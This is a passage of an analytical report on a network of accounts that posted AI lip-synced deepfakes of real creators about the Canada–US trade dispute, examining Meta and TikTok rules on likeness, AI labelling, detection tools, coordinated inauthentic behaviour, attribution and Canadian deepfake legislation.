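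The case based on the interview is closer to Hetherington's. A young woman had spoken to a news outlet as a volunteer for a campaign on women's health education. Someone altered the footage so that she appeared to introduce herself as a newly appointed health official, exercise at a gym and give dietary advice while eating junk food. Like Hetherington, she had appeared in a real video about one subject, and the altered version had her speak about another.

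Meta left this video up too, because the post did not insult the woman's appearance and the imagery rule did not cover invented conduct. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the Board found the video broke the bullying and harassment policy. The video was part of a series of AI-altered images and videos mocking the woman, some of which had tens of millions of views. Raven's reel did not mock Hetherington, so it is uncertain whether the Board would have reached the same result for her.

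The Board's proposed rule change would help her more than its ruling. The Board recommended that Meta widen its "unwanted manipulated imagery" rule to cover deepfakes that show private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did. That would bring Meta's rule close to TikTok's, but it would still leave out public figures, and so perhaps creators with large followings.

The Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" to deal with the growth of AI content (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). It wanted tougher penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive AI content, and lower placement in users' feeds for videos labelled high-risk. Tougher penalties would have been particularly useful against the Jikh account. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta confirmed that it had not penalised the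 user in the councillor's case for failing to disclose the use of AI.

The Oversight Board had raised similar concerns that June in *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, when it overturned Meta's decision to leave a reportedly AI-generated video of a woman on Instagram. It also suggested ways to make reporting easier for ordinary people, according to *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* (Moon, 2026).

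Meta welcomed the September decision on the campaigner and said it would comply within seven days. It also promised to act, where technically possible, on content that was "identical and in the same context". That promise would do little against a network that writes a new script for each copy of a clip. Meta said only that it would review the recommendations and post its initial responses. Its 60 days to respond ended on 16 November, four days after the McGill report came out, and it is unclear what Meta decided.

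### Should impersonation cover any stolen face?

The best argument for a broad reading is that many people who watch short videos see a face and hear a voice but never look at the account name. A rule that depends on the name is also easy to evade, because an operator can take everything recognisable about Hetherington and call the account Raven. Under a broad reading, using her face to deliver words she never said would be impersonation whatever the account was called. The broad reading would also bring a heavier penalty, since the penalty for impersonation under TikTok's 2023 rules was a ban on the whole account.

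Parody and commentary are the main difficulty. Comedians imitate politicians, fans fill accounts with an actor's pictures, and critics play clips of the people they criticise. All use someone else's face, often without permission. If that were enough for an account ban, people could use the rule to silence their critics, and moderators working quickly would make many mistakes.

In the 2024 case *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections*, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for enforcing its bullying policy too widely. A broader impersonation rule could lead to more mistakes of this kind.

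But a parody defence can also protect a damaging fake. Meta decided not to label the councillor video partly because it considered the video satire that reversed her public position. The councillor said the words contradicted everything she stood for. Both descriptions could be true, but a viewer who did not know her politics could not tell that the video was a joke.

The network's videos are much harder to defend as parody. They did not disclose their use of AI, and viewers could find no joke in a stranger calmly discussing job losses. The videos were also not commentary on Hetherington or Jikh, because the scripts were not about either creator.

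A likeness rule aimed at altered speech therefore seems better than a broad impersonation rule. It would allow most commentary, because a critic who plays a real clip has not changed what the person said. Parody would still need an exception, which could sensibly require clear disclosure. A platform could then ban accounts that repeatedly broke the rule, which would provide most of the benefit of treating this use of a person's face as impersonation.

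### Cole Bennett's fakes

The line between private people and public figures is awkward for creators like Cole Bennett. He holds no office, but hundreds of thousands of people follow his political commentary. Because of that following, he could lose the protection that Meta's rule gives private people.

Under TikTok's 2023 wording, he would have had a good case whether he counted as a private adult or a public figure. As a private adult, he could object to any AI version of himself. As a public figure, he could object to one that endorsed a side in Alberta's referendum, or to any realistic one that did not disclose that it was made with AI.

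The fakes that Bennett's followers sent him have not been shown to come from the network. Serapio tells Bennett's story alongside the McGill findings but does not say that any of the 293 accounts posted those videos. The timing and subject are consistent with a link, since the fakes appeared in October, when the network was posting heavily and Bennett was making videos about the referendum, one of the network's subjects.

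The fakes of Bennett and Serapio may not have come from the network. Bennett described "an AI voice over my video" and did not mention redrawn lips, so his fakes may have been cruder than Raven's. Serapio calls the October fakes the "latest incidents", which suggests that people had copied him before. Any that appeared before 7 August would predate the network's first known video. Someone could settle whether the network made his fakes by comparing the accounts that posted them with McGill's list, or by looking for the network's repeated captions and typos.

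### TikTok's likeness detection tool

Bennett learned of the fakes because his followers sent them to him. TikTok's new likeness detection tool is meant to make people less dependent on others happening to notice fakes of them.

Reports differ on who can use TikTok's deepfake detection tool. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, describes a tool for politicians and government officials, and Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) also says it is aimed at politicians. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) adds accounts with many followers. The difference matters here because the people in this case are creators, not politicians.

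An eligible person first proves their identity through a certified outside service. Otherwise, someone could register another person's face and use the tool to track and report videos of them. The tool then notifies the person about suspicious videos or accounts, which they can report to TikTok's security staff for investigation. Removal is not automatic, which makes sense because a creator may have agreed to some AI videos and the tool could also flag parody.

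Face matching should easily catch a lip-sync deepfake, since most of the face is real. But the tool is for finding AI-generated content, and it is unclear whether TikTok has to recognise a video as AI-made before it will alert the person shown. If it does, the tool could miss most videos like the network's, which rarely carried TikTok's AI label.

Bennett is the most likely of the three creators to qualify, if he has enough TikTok followers. Hetherington and Jikh could also qualify if their TikTok accounts are large, though the follower threshold is not known. Hetherington is American and may not have access to the tool. A separate company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture (2026), told California that it had become the platform's provider in January 2026, and it is unclear whether that company offers the tool.

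Creators who do not qualify can use a more limited free service that TikTok also launched. It lets anyone upload a file to check whether it came from software owned by TikTok or its parent company, ByteDance, such as the video editor CapCut. The user must already have found the suspicious video, and a negative result means little because the operator could have used another company's software.

Neither tool would have found Raven's reel or the six Jikh reels, which were on Instagram. Meta has tested facial recognition against "celeb-bait", scams that use celebrities' faces, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*. The trade-war videos had no visible way of making money, so a system built to catch scams might not have flagged them even if it recognised the faces.

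## Why AI labels missed most of the videos

The network's operators did not disclose the use of AI in any of its 3,201 videos, so any AI label had to come from the platforms. Steel found that TikTok's systems labelled only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage, but they labelled 92% of those with AI avatars, according to a summary of the McGill report.

### What posters have to disclose

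TikTok requires a label on realistic images, audio and video that are entirely AI-generated or significantly edited with AI, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s AI-created health content raises new risks for platform users*. *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) explains that basic AI edits are exempt. Under the 2024 guidelines, users could disclose AI content with TikTok's own label or with a caption, watermark or sticker.

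A lip-sync deepfake needs a label because AI has altered the speaker's mouth and usually generated the voice too. The McGill researchers classified 94% of the voices as synthetic. If that share holds across the network, nearly every video would have needed a label for its audio alone.

TikTok may remove an AI video if the poster doesn't label it, Social Media Today reported when TikTok launched the labelling feature. But TikTok sometimes adds the label itself instead. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) described two accounts that used AI to copy real creators' videos word for word. Labels appeared on their videos after NPR published the story. It is unclear how TikTok chooses between labelling and removal, or whether it also shows undisclosed AI videos to fewer people.

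The exact wording of Meta's disclosure rule in November 2026 is not established, but the Scottish councillor's case shows that Meta does not always respond to a breach with a label or a penalty.

### How the platforms add labels themselves

Some AI tools use an industry standard called C2PA Content Credentials to attach a record to the metadata (information stored alongside the picture and sound) of each file they produce. The platform can read this record when someone uploads the file and add a label. When TikTok adopted the system, The Business of Fashion pointed out that both the toolmaker and the platform have to take part. Meta said it planned to use Content Credentials too.

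TikTok (2025) acknowledged that metadata labels can disappear when someone edits a video elsewhere or uploads it again, so it planned to add invisible watermarks to content made with its own AI tools. These watermarks are hidden patterns in the picture itself, which makes them harder to remove, and only TikTok can read them.

Meta has a similar watermark, Content Seal, for content made with its tools. Heavy editing can damage such watermarks. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) cites a Reuters analysis from July in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's AI images after cropping.

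Neither method helps if the operator uses a tool that leaves no record or watermark. The platform then has to rely on detection models, which look for traces of AI in the content.

By November 2025 TikTok had labelled more than 1.3 billion videos using these methods and posters' own disclosures. That total does not measure how many AI videos TikTok missed. Indicator audited hundreds of synthetic images and videos that October and found that platforms frequently failed to label them.

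### How to read the 4% and the 92%

The number of videos behind each percentage is unknown, but small samples are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even with only 50 videos of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 1% to 14% for real footage and about 81% to 97% for avatars.

How the researchers classified the videos matters more, and that is not established either. Avatars take more judgement to classify than real footage, because there is no original to match them with. If the researchers treated TikTok's label as a clue, the 92% would be partly circular, because they would have been more likely to recognise avatars that TikTok had already labelled. This problem would affect the 4% less, since an original video is good evidence whether or not the copy has a label.

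No poster disclosed AI, so TikTok must have added the avatar labels itself. Its detection models may have recognised the generated faces, or the avatar software may have left metadata or a watermark that TikTok could read. In the second case, the 92% would reflect the operators' choice of software and would be weak evidence of how well TikTok detects AI.

The percentages therefore show that TikTok missed almost all of the altered real footage, but not why. The operators may have used lip-sync tools that left no mark, or edited the mark out. The other likely reason is that the videos were mostly genuine footage.

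### Why mostly genuine footage is harder to flag

AI had altered only the lips and lower face in Raven's reel, so a detector had much less to find than in a fully generated video.

A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a detector gives each patch of the picture a score from 0 for real to 1 for generated, then labels any video with an average above 0.5. Suppose also that it gives generated patches 0.9 and real ones 0.1. An avatar video would average 0.9 and get a label. If the redrawn mouth filled 5% of the picture, a lip-sync deepfake would average:

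0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

That is barely above the 0.1 for an unaltered video. TikTok's models are surely more sophisticated than this, but any system that evaluates the picture as a whole has some version of the problem.

A detector could analyze only the mouth, but it would then have fewer pixels to use, some of them blurred by compression. It would also wrongly label many genuine videos. If 1,000 of every million videos of people talking are lip-sync deepfakes, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine videos would label 900 deepfakes and 9,990 genuine videos, or about eleven wrong labels for every correct one.

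Checking the voice along with the face could help reduce those mistakes. A synthetic voice alone is weak evidence of a deepfake, because plenty of harmless videos use one to read a script over pictures. But when a real person's lips closely match a synthetic voice, AI has probably altered the lips too. The video might be an honest dub into another language, but it would still need a label under TikTok's rule. The combined check would suit this network well because so many of its voices were synthetic.

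Some newer detectors do not depend on watermarks. EBU describes one from the chipmaker Nvidia that looks for statistical traces of AI and scores each frame as well as the whole video. EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version, and it is unclear how well the detector handles real footage with a redrawn mouth.

Siwei Lyu, who researches deepfake detection, argues that "simply looking harder at pixels" will no longer be enough. He wants more use of cryptographic signatures, which let software check where a video came from. A signature on Hetherington's June video could have helped prove that hers was the original. But it would not have made Raven's unsigned copy look suspicious unless most genuine videos were signed too.

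### Whether TikTok's public checker could have caught them

TikTok's free checker is unlikely to fix the problem with these videos. TikTok quietly released a preview in the summer of 2026, according to EBU, and promoted the tool at a safety summit in November. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that people can use it without a TikTok account.

The checker looks for C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks from the AI tools in TikTok, CapCut and three other ByteDance products: Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit. It accepts videos of up to 100 megabytes. TikTok warns that the checker can miss AI content if the metadata is gone, the watermark has degraded or the file predates these signals.

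The videos are probably not too old to carry the watermarks. TikTok (2026) said in March that it would start adding them within weeks, and the network's first known video dates from August. But TikTok can already read the same signals when someone uploads a video. If it found none in the 96% of real-footage videos it left unlabelled, the public checker would probably find none either.

TikTok's checker could be more useful for the Instagram reels, because Meta cannot read TikTok's watermarks. If Raven's operator used a ByteDance tool to redraw Hetherington's mouth, and the watermark survived, the checker might identify the reel as AI-made. Meta's public checker would help only if the operator had used Meta's tools.

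Researchers could also run the network's avatar videos through TikTok's checker. Positive results would mean the operators had made or edited them with ByteDance software, which would largely explain the 92%.

### What the comments can show

Without a label, viewers had to spot the fakes themselves. The McGill researchers found that 6.3% of the comments they examined raised the possibility of fakery, bots or propaganda. The share that identified a deepfake may be much smaller, because someone can call a video propaganda while believing the person in it is really speaking.

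The 6.3% of comments that were sceptical could still have been enough to warn many viewers. If they were spread evenly, someone who read ten comments would have about a 48% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.937¹⁰). But they may have clustered under a few obvious fakes, leaving the other videos with none.

The remaining 93.7% of comments do not show that their writers believed the videos. Someone may suspect a fake and still want to argue about tariffs. Most viewers never comment, and an account's operator can delete replies that question a video. Some people raise their doubts elsewhere, as Cole Bennett's followers did when they sent him the fakes.

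A comment that argues with Hetherington by name would be better evidence of belief than silence, but only about that one commenter. To find out how many people the videos fooled, researchers would have to show the videos to a sample of viewers and ask whether they thought the videos were real.

### Whether a label would have been enough

A Canadian study suggests that an ordinary AI label would have done little. *Human or AI*, from the think tank The Dais, tested several kinds of label on AI-generated content that Canadian residents saw in an imitation of Facebook. Small labels had no meaningful effect on whether people trusted or shared the content. The only label that significantly reduced exposure covered the whole screen until the user dismissed it, and no social media platform used one like that. People may behave differently on TikTok, where videos play one after another, but a small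 notice is at least as easy to miss there.

The wording is also a problem. Viewers who see "AI-generated" learn that software helped make a video, but not that Hetherington never discussed Alberta's referendum. The same label could apply to a video in which a creator had dubbed her own speech. TikTok could add that Hetherington never discussed the referendum, but it would first have to establish that her words were fabricated, and it would then have good reason to remove the video.

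Inconsistent labelling can make matters worse, because people who often see AI labels may assume that a video without one is real. DFRLab found that X put a "manipulated media" label on some posts of the fake Mark Carney announcement but not on others with the same footage. On TikTok, a viewer who relied on the label would have seen a warning about most of the network's avatars but almost none of its stolen faces.

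In the clause recorded by ConductAtlas, TikTok's ban on misleading or harmful AI content is separate from its labelling requirement, so a video reporting an invented ultimatum from Trump would be banned even with a label. A fabricated opinion could fall under the same ban if it harmed the person shown giving it.

The avatar videos suggest that a higher label rate alone would have changed little. TikTok had recognised AI in most of them without any disclosure from their posters, yet every account on McGill's list was still active on 11 November.

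## Whether the network met the rules on coordinated fake accounts

AI labels and likeness rules apply to individual videos. Both companies also ban networks of fake accounts, and under those rules they can remove a whole network without showing that each video broke a rule. The network McGill found probably met Meta's definition. Whether it met TikTok's depends on what the operators were trying to achieve, which is the part of the case researchers understand least.

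### The two definitions

Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy describes such behaviour as deception by a network of fake accounts or pages "controlled by the same individual or individuals". The accounts might hide who runs them or where those people are, or help someone evade Meta's other rules. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is a "particularly sophisticated" form of this, in which false identities must be central to the operation and the operators must use "adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference.

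An earlier version also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", according to the change log in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*. Meta has since dropped that condition and a separate category for operations by governments. The current wording was in place by late September 2026 and unchanged in late November, so it almost certainly applied when McGill published its report.

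TikTok's most detailed wording, from March 2023, defines a covert influence operation as "attempting to sway public opinion" while misleading TikTok's systems or users about an account's identity, origin, operating location, popularity or purpose. The definition does not mention coordination, although TikTok (2020) had earlier banned "coordinated inauthentic activities" with much the same aim. The overview of the September 2025 guidelines, archived by ConductAtlas (2026), has only a short ban on accounts that "mislead or try to manipulate our platform". The wording in force by November 2026 is not established, so the 2023 definition is only a guide.

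| Question | Meta, coordinated inauthentic behaviour (2026) | TikTok, covert influence operation (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Must the same people control several accounts? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| What is the deception about? | Mainly identity or origin, with false identities central to the operation | Identity, origin, operating location, popularity or purpose |
| Must the operators be trying to sway opinion? | No longer | Yes |
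| Must they use methods to evade detection or look authentic? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Must the company know who they are? | No | No |

### Rules that need less proof

Both companies could remove the same accounts under simpler rules. Meta's *Community Standards* (2026) include separate policies on spam and on authentic identity. TikTok's 2023 guidelines counted accounts run in bulk or through unauthorised automation as spam. A moderator applying that rule did not have to show that the accounts were deceptive or establish their operators' aims.

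To act against a single fake persona, TikTok needed only evidence of that account's intent to mislead. Its fake-engagement rule covered the trade in followers and likes, and nobody has shown that this network's operators took part in that trade.

Under the 2023 guidelines, spam and impersonation carried the same penalty as a covert influence operation, so TikTok could have removed all 257 accounts as spam without taking a view on political influence. CTV News wrote that the accounts TikTok took down were associated with a network, but "network" may be the journalists' word and not a finding by TikTok.

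A finding of coordination would make more difference at Meta, which takes down each adversarial network "as a whole, rather than removing them piecemeal", according to Meta's *Security*. Meta might remove only Raven if it judged the account to be spam, but if it decided that Raven belonged to a coordinated operation, its investigators should look for the other 35 Instagram accounts and any that McGill missed. However, Meta needs "additional information and/or context" to enforce its rule on coordination, so a moderator handling one user's complaint probably could not apply it.

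### One false story on 129 accounts

In the network's most-played story, which was false, Trump issued a 48-hour ultimatum and Mark Carney responded by cancelling $8 billion in US defence contracts. The story appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts and drew 5.1 million plays, according to CityNews Toronto's *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026), a Canadian Press report.

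Those accounts made up 44% of the network, and at least 97 of them posted the story only once. The videos averaged about 31,700 plays, more than four times the average for the whole network. Posting a story from so many accounts gives a recommendation system many chances to promote it.

The story is useful evidence of coordination because it was false. If Trump had really issued an ultimatum, hundreds of unconnected accounts would have covered it within hours in similar words. But someone had to invent this one, so the accounts must have worked from shared material or copied the story from one another or from another source.

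The ultimatum story alone doesn't rule out copying. The researchers also built their list by tracing shared titles and captions, so the accounts on it were bound to have some stories in common. This means the ultimatum story is not fully independent evidence that the accounts belonged together.

Closely timed posts would be evidence of coordination. In 2025 the social media analysis firm Graphika studied a network of X accounts that posted about tariffs. *Tariff Tirade*, its report, describes 87 posts in 19 minutes that all linked to the same Le Monde article. That is about one every 13 seconds, which is very hard to explain as strangers copying one another. It is not established how quickly the ultimatum spread through the 129 accounts. If they all posted it within an hour, coordination would be the obvious explanation, but if it took three weeks, copying would be plausible.

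The editing method is harder to copy than a story or a caption because a video like Raven's takes several steps to make. If hundreds of accounts posting the same scripts also used that method, they probably had a common source.

That source could still have been a supplier with many customers. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators" who reached millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. They used paid actors and AI writing, and made the videos as a business. If someone sold ready-made trade-war videos to dozens of buyers, the buyers' accounts would share scripts and even typos even if they had different owners.

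It still seems most likely that one person or group controlled most of the accounts, because the accounts grew together, covered the same narrow subject and had no visible way of earning money for separate buyers. Meta and TikTok could check by looking for shared devices, internet addresses and phone numbers.

### Who the accounts pretended to be

The evidence of deception is much stronger. Meta's rule requires that false identities be central to the operation, and Raven, an invented person with a stolen face, fits that condition. Without the stolen faces, much of the network's output would have been a synthetic voice reading a script.

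The narrators presented themselves as Canadian in some videos and American in others, CityNews Toronto reported, though the operators almost certainly worked in neither country. Meta's rule covers deception about origin as well as identity, so a false claim to be Canadian could break it even when the narrator was an AI avatar.

Instagram's label placing Raven in China complicates this slightly, because anyone who opened the profile could have seen that the location was odd for an account focused on Alberta. But Instagram added the label, and few people watching a reel would have looked for it.

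Some viewers took the narrators for real people, though neither company's definition requires that anyone be deceived. About one in ten comments thanked the narrators, praised them or told them to check their facts.

Meta's condition about adversarial methods is also fairly easy to meet, because the methods can serve either to evade detection or to appear authentic. The only obvious purpose of redrawing Hetherington's lips was to make the new voice look like hers. The McGill researchers think the real footage probably also kept TikTok from flagging the videos as AI. It is not known whether the operators chose real footage for that reason, but Meta would not need to prove that they did.

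The network is hardest to judge against the "particularly sophisticated" part of Meta's rule, since Meta does not define the phrase. The operators could produce more than 100 videos a day, many of them convincing enough to draw earnest replies. But they also repeated typos across accounts and left Chinese-language settings on some accounts.

Such carelessness does not rule out a serious operation. Some of the X accounts that Graphika studied gave their location as "CaliforniaCaliforniaCalifornia", and others replied to a post about Bitcoin with a comment about drug manufacturing in China. Graphika still concluded that they belonged to a politically motivated influence operation. Meta could reasonably judge the network McGill identified to be sophisticated or not, but the network would break Meta's basic rule on inauthentic behaviour even if Meta judged it unsophisticated.

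### What the network was for

The McGill researchers suggest that the operators could be growing audiences to use later, testing a tool or service, or taking payment to influence Canadians.

Political influence is the natural suspicion, given the subject and the autumn's votes. The accounts took both sides of the trade dispute, which would have suited a client who wanted Canadians to quarrel better than one who wanted them to accept US tariffs or resist them. Steel writes that the operators were willing to spread falsehoods that set Canadians "against each other", but that doesn't necessarily mean division was their goal.

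Audience-building would explain the contradictions better, because an operator who only wants viewers has no reason to be consistent. By November the approach had not worked very well, at least on TikTok, where the accounts had gained about one follower for every 300 to 600 plays. But most of the accounts were only a few weeks old, and the operators may have expected more followers later.

If the operators were testing automated production, that would explain the six contradictory Jikh reels, and also the network's rapid growth if an early trial had gone well. It would not explain why they chose Canada, unless they had found that videos about the trade war drew plays.

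The lack of visible income makes an ordinary advertising business less likely but does little to distinguish between the other explanations. Payments from a client would not be visible on the accounts. Someone planning to sell the accounts or advertise on them later would have no income yet, and an account with around 120 followers would be worth little to buyers or advertisers.

The explanations can overlap, since an operator could test a tool on Canadians and then offer it to a political client. On the present evidence, testing or audience-building seems somewhat more likely than an attempt to persuade Canadians of a particular position, though an attempt to divide them is harder to rule out.

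The researchers' data might help show whether the operators wanted views or had a political goal. If they wanted views, their scripts should have imitated recent successful videos, and the invented ultimatum should have led to a run of similar stories. If they had a political goal, they should have kept to certain subjects even when the videos got few views.

The operator's motive could decide the case under TikTok's rules, but it matters much less under Meta's current wording than it would have under the earlier version. Someone testing software on a divisive subject may not be "attempting to sway public opinion", even if the videos do sway some people. TikTok could reasonably infer the attempt from thousands of political videos posted under false identities, or it could avoid the question by applying its rules on spam and impersonation.

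### Where the operators were

Steel bases the finding that the network was run from outside North America on the times of day when the accounts were registered and when they posted. Activity dropped when it was night in East and Southeast Asia. Beijing was 12 hours ahead of Toronto for nearly all of the period, so a lull from midnight to 6 a.m. in Beijing, for example, would have run from noon to 6 p.m. in Toronto. People working in Toronto would be unlikely to stop every afternoon.

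Posting times are imperfect evidence because software can publish a video at any hour. An operator might also schedule posts for when Canadians are watching, and a Canadian evening is morning in much of East Asia. Registration times avoid the second problem because opening an account at a particular hour doesn't attract more viewers. But if the operators bought their accounts, the registration times would reflect the seller's working day.

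Even good evidence of a time zone does not identify a country, because Beijing shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, among other places. Serapio reported that the operators were possibly in "east or south Asia", but the night-time pattern in the McGill report corresponds to East and Southeast Asia.

The only clue to the accounts' location is that some, but not all, had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China. These details make it more likely that the accounts were based in China, but many people elsewhere use Chinese, and a second-hand account or phone could keep its previous owner's settings.

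The accounts' content does not support blaming China's government. According to the McGill researchers, the accounts did not push any foreign government's narratives. A private company, a freelancer or a student in China could also have left the same traces as a state agency. The researchers therefore do not attribute the network to the Chinese government or to anyone else.

Neither company's definition requires that kind of attribution. Meta has to establish that the same people control the accounts, which it could do from technical records without learning anyone's name. To call the network foreign interference, Meta would also need to know that the operators were outside the country they targeted. The McGill evidence supports that well, since the network aimed mostly at Canadians and almost certainly operated from another continent. TikTok's 2023 definition listed "operating location"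 among the things an account could mislead people about, but it did not require TikTok to know who the operators were working for.

### Two earlier networks linked to China

In August 2023, Meta removed thousands of accounts from the Spamouflage campaign, which it linked to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The campaign had been running since around 2018 and targeted Taiwan, Australia, the United States, Britain, Japan and Chinese speakers abroad, according to Tech.co's *Meta Deletes Thousands of Facebook and Insta ‘Spamouflage’ Accounts*. Its operators had spent about $3,500 on advertising.

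More than half a million accounts followed at least one of its pages or groups. But Meta thought many of those followers came from fake-engagement farms, and they were in places such as Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, which the campaign probably wasn't targeting, according to *Facebook china disinformation campaign transparency report*, a reposted Verge article. The network McGill found had far fewer followers on TikTok, but most of them were in the countries the videos discussed.

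Meta began acting against Spamouflage in 2019, four years before that mass removal. The operators responded partly by moving to smaller sites, including a Chinese financial forum and a local forum in Melbourne. Publishing details of a campaign can at least help the people who run such sites know what to look for.

The 2025 network on X is closer in subject. Graphika found at least 1,070 accounts that criticised US tariffs while posing as ordinary users in the United States and elsewhere. Some copied their biographies from real people's LinkedIn profiles, and many reposted real users' text. Between 15 and 18 April 2025, 96.7% of the accounts used at least one of the same eight hashtags. One group praised Canada's resistance to Washington and shared articles about protests in Vancouver and Ottawa under #HandsOffCanadian.

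Graphika could not attribute the accounts to a known operation or a specific actor either, but it judged that the operators were "very likely aligned with the interests of China" (it defines "very likely" as an 80 to 95% probability). It based this judgment on similarities to earlier Chinese state operations and on the accounts' content, which opposed US tariffs and American forces in Japan and promoted China's visa-free transit policy to tourists.

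The McGill network shows no comparable pattern, since its videos took both sides of the trade dispute. Graphika's reasoning would therefore provide little basis for linking the operators to Beijing, even with better evidence that they were in China than Graphika published for the accounts it studied.

In the two older cases, Meta removed Spamouflage accounts as a network and published its reasons, but it is unclear whether X removed the accounts in Graphika's report.

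### What a public listing would add

Meta publishes its findings on coordinated networks in adversarial threat reports. The latest known one, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), includes a study of influence operations that use AI. It came out on 27 August, 20 days after the network's first known video and 11 weeks before McGill's report. Meta switched to publishing its integrity reports twice a year in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so the next threat report may not appear until early 2027. It is unclear whether Meta has listed the network anywhere else.

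TikTok reports more often. TikTok (2025) referred to monthly disclosures of the covert influence operations it had disrupted. It is also unclear whether its disclosures for autumn 2026 include the McGill network.

A listing would tell the public more than a statement that some accounts are gone. When TikTok introduced its detailed format in 2024, each entry gave the number of accounts, their total followers and a short description of the operators' aims, according to TechBriefly's *No more secrets* (2024). TikTok reported disrupting 15 operations and removing 3,001 accounts in the first four months of that year, an average of 200 accounts per operation. The TikTok part of the McGill network had 257 accounts, slightly more than that average.

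Meta has listed networks about as small as the Instagram part of the McGill network. Its August report described an Iranian network with four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, whose operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. A similar entry for the McGill network could show how many of the 36 accounts Meta had removed, whether it had found others and where it thought the operators were.

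Ordinary removals are hard to trace because they are counted in very large totals. TikTok's US service removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and blocked nearly 65 million spam accounts from being created, according to *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026). The McGill network's 257 TikTok accounts would be less than 0.002% of those 14 million. If TikTok removed them as spam, a global total could include them without anyone outside the company being able to tell.

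The network's absence from a company's published reports would be weak evidence that the company had rejected McGill's findings. Meta shares its findings on coordinated networks "whenever possible" and says its threat reports do not cover everything it removes under the policy. It could have investigated the 36 Instagram accounts and agreed with the researchers without publishing anything, or decided that the evidence of common control was too weak.

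## How Canadian officials and commentators responded

Canadian officials have said about as little about the network as Meta has. There is no known public statement on it from any federal minister or opposition MP, from Global Affairs Canada or Elections Canada, or from any official in Alberta, Quebec or British Columbia. A remark made in committee or to a French-language outlet could have gone largely unnoticed.

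On 12 August 2026, five days after the network's first known video and three months before McGill's report, an Ontario cabinet minister asked Ottawa for "an all-out ban on AI deepfakes and impersonations", as Fox (2026) reported in *Ontario cabinet minister calls for ‘all-out ban on AI deepfakes and impersonations’*. Taken literally, such a ban would cover a deepfake that uses a stranger's face in a video about tariffs, which neither of the federal government's measures would prohibit. It would also cover a comedian's AI-made parody of a premier, so legislators would have to write exceptions.

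Serapio named three federal measures against deepfakes and disinformation: the Strong and Free Elections Act, the Safe Social Media Act and more money for the Global Affairs unit that exposes foreign campaigns. The government introduced both bills months before the network became public, so neither is a response to it.

| Measure | Status in mid-November 2026 | Who has to comply | Effect on a private creator's face in a political video | Maximum penalty |
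|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and Free Elections Act | Royal assent on 18 June | People who make or distribute deepfakes of political figures | None | Raised for certain violations |
| Safe Social Media Act | At committee | Companies that run large social media services | A label, but no duty to remove | $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater |
| Money for the Global Affairs unit | Announced | No one | Possible public exposure if a foreign state is responsible | None |

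### The ban on deepfakes of politicians

The Strong and Free Elections Act became law seven weeks before the network's first known video. It bans making or distributing imitations of the image or voice of political figures, such as candidates and party leaders, if people are likely to mistake them for the real person, according to BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*. Parody and satire are exempt. When the government introduced the bill in March, it said the ban targeted sophisticated video deepfakes of candidates intended to mislead Canadians, according to a Canadian Press report in the Lethbridge Herald, *Election bill takes aim at deepfakes, long ballots, threats to nomination contests* (2026).

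Ashley Hetherington, Andrei Jikh and Cole Bennett are not political figures in that sense, although Bennett talks about politics professionally. The invented 48-hour ultimatum probably falls outside the ban too, because a video in which an influencer appears to repeat a false claim about Mark Carney does not imitate Carney's face or voice. The 2025 deepfake that showed Carney announcing car regulations is much closer to what the ban covers.

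ThreatCluster's *Canada's New Election Bill Targets Deepfakes and Foreign Interference* (2026), a summary of a Global News report, describes protections that apply year-round, so a deepfake of a party leader could be illegal even outside a campaign. The ban would not cover a deepfake of Hetherington, even on polling day.

Other parts of the Act also seem unlikely to cover the network. The official summary in Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Canada Elections Act* (2026) mentions new or modified prohibitions on foreign influence in the electoral process and on false or misleading information about elections. The network's operators almost certainly worked abroad, and they spread falsehoods during an autumn with several votes. But the Act governs federal elections, and those votes were provincial or American. Most of the network's plays also came from videos about the trade war, and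 mentioning a referendum would not make those videos election material.

The Commissioner of Canada Elections enforces the law, according to the Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026). A higher fine would do little to deter an anonymous operator on another continent. The Commissioner's new powers over people who conspire to break the Act, or counsel others to do so, could be more useful if a Canadian client had ordered deepfakes of a candidate, but there is no evidence of such a client in this case.

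Critics say the deepfake ban is broad enough to cover political memes and cartoons and could let the government police satire, according to Improve the News' *Canada targets AI deepfakes foreign meddling in elections* (2026). Supporters call the same provisions common sense. The exemption answers much of the critics' objection. So does the requirement that people be likely to mistake the imitation for the real person, since hardly anyone would make that mistake with a cartoon.

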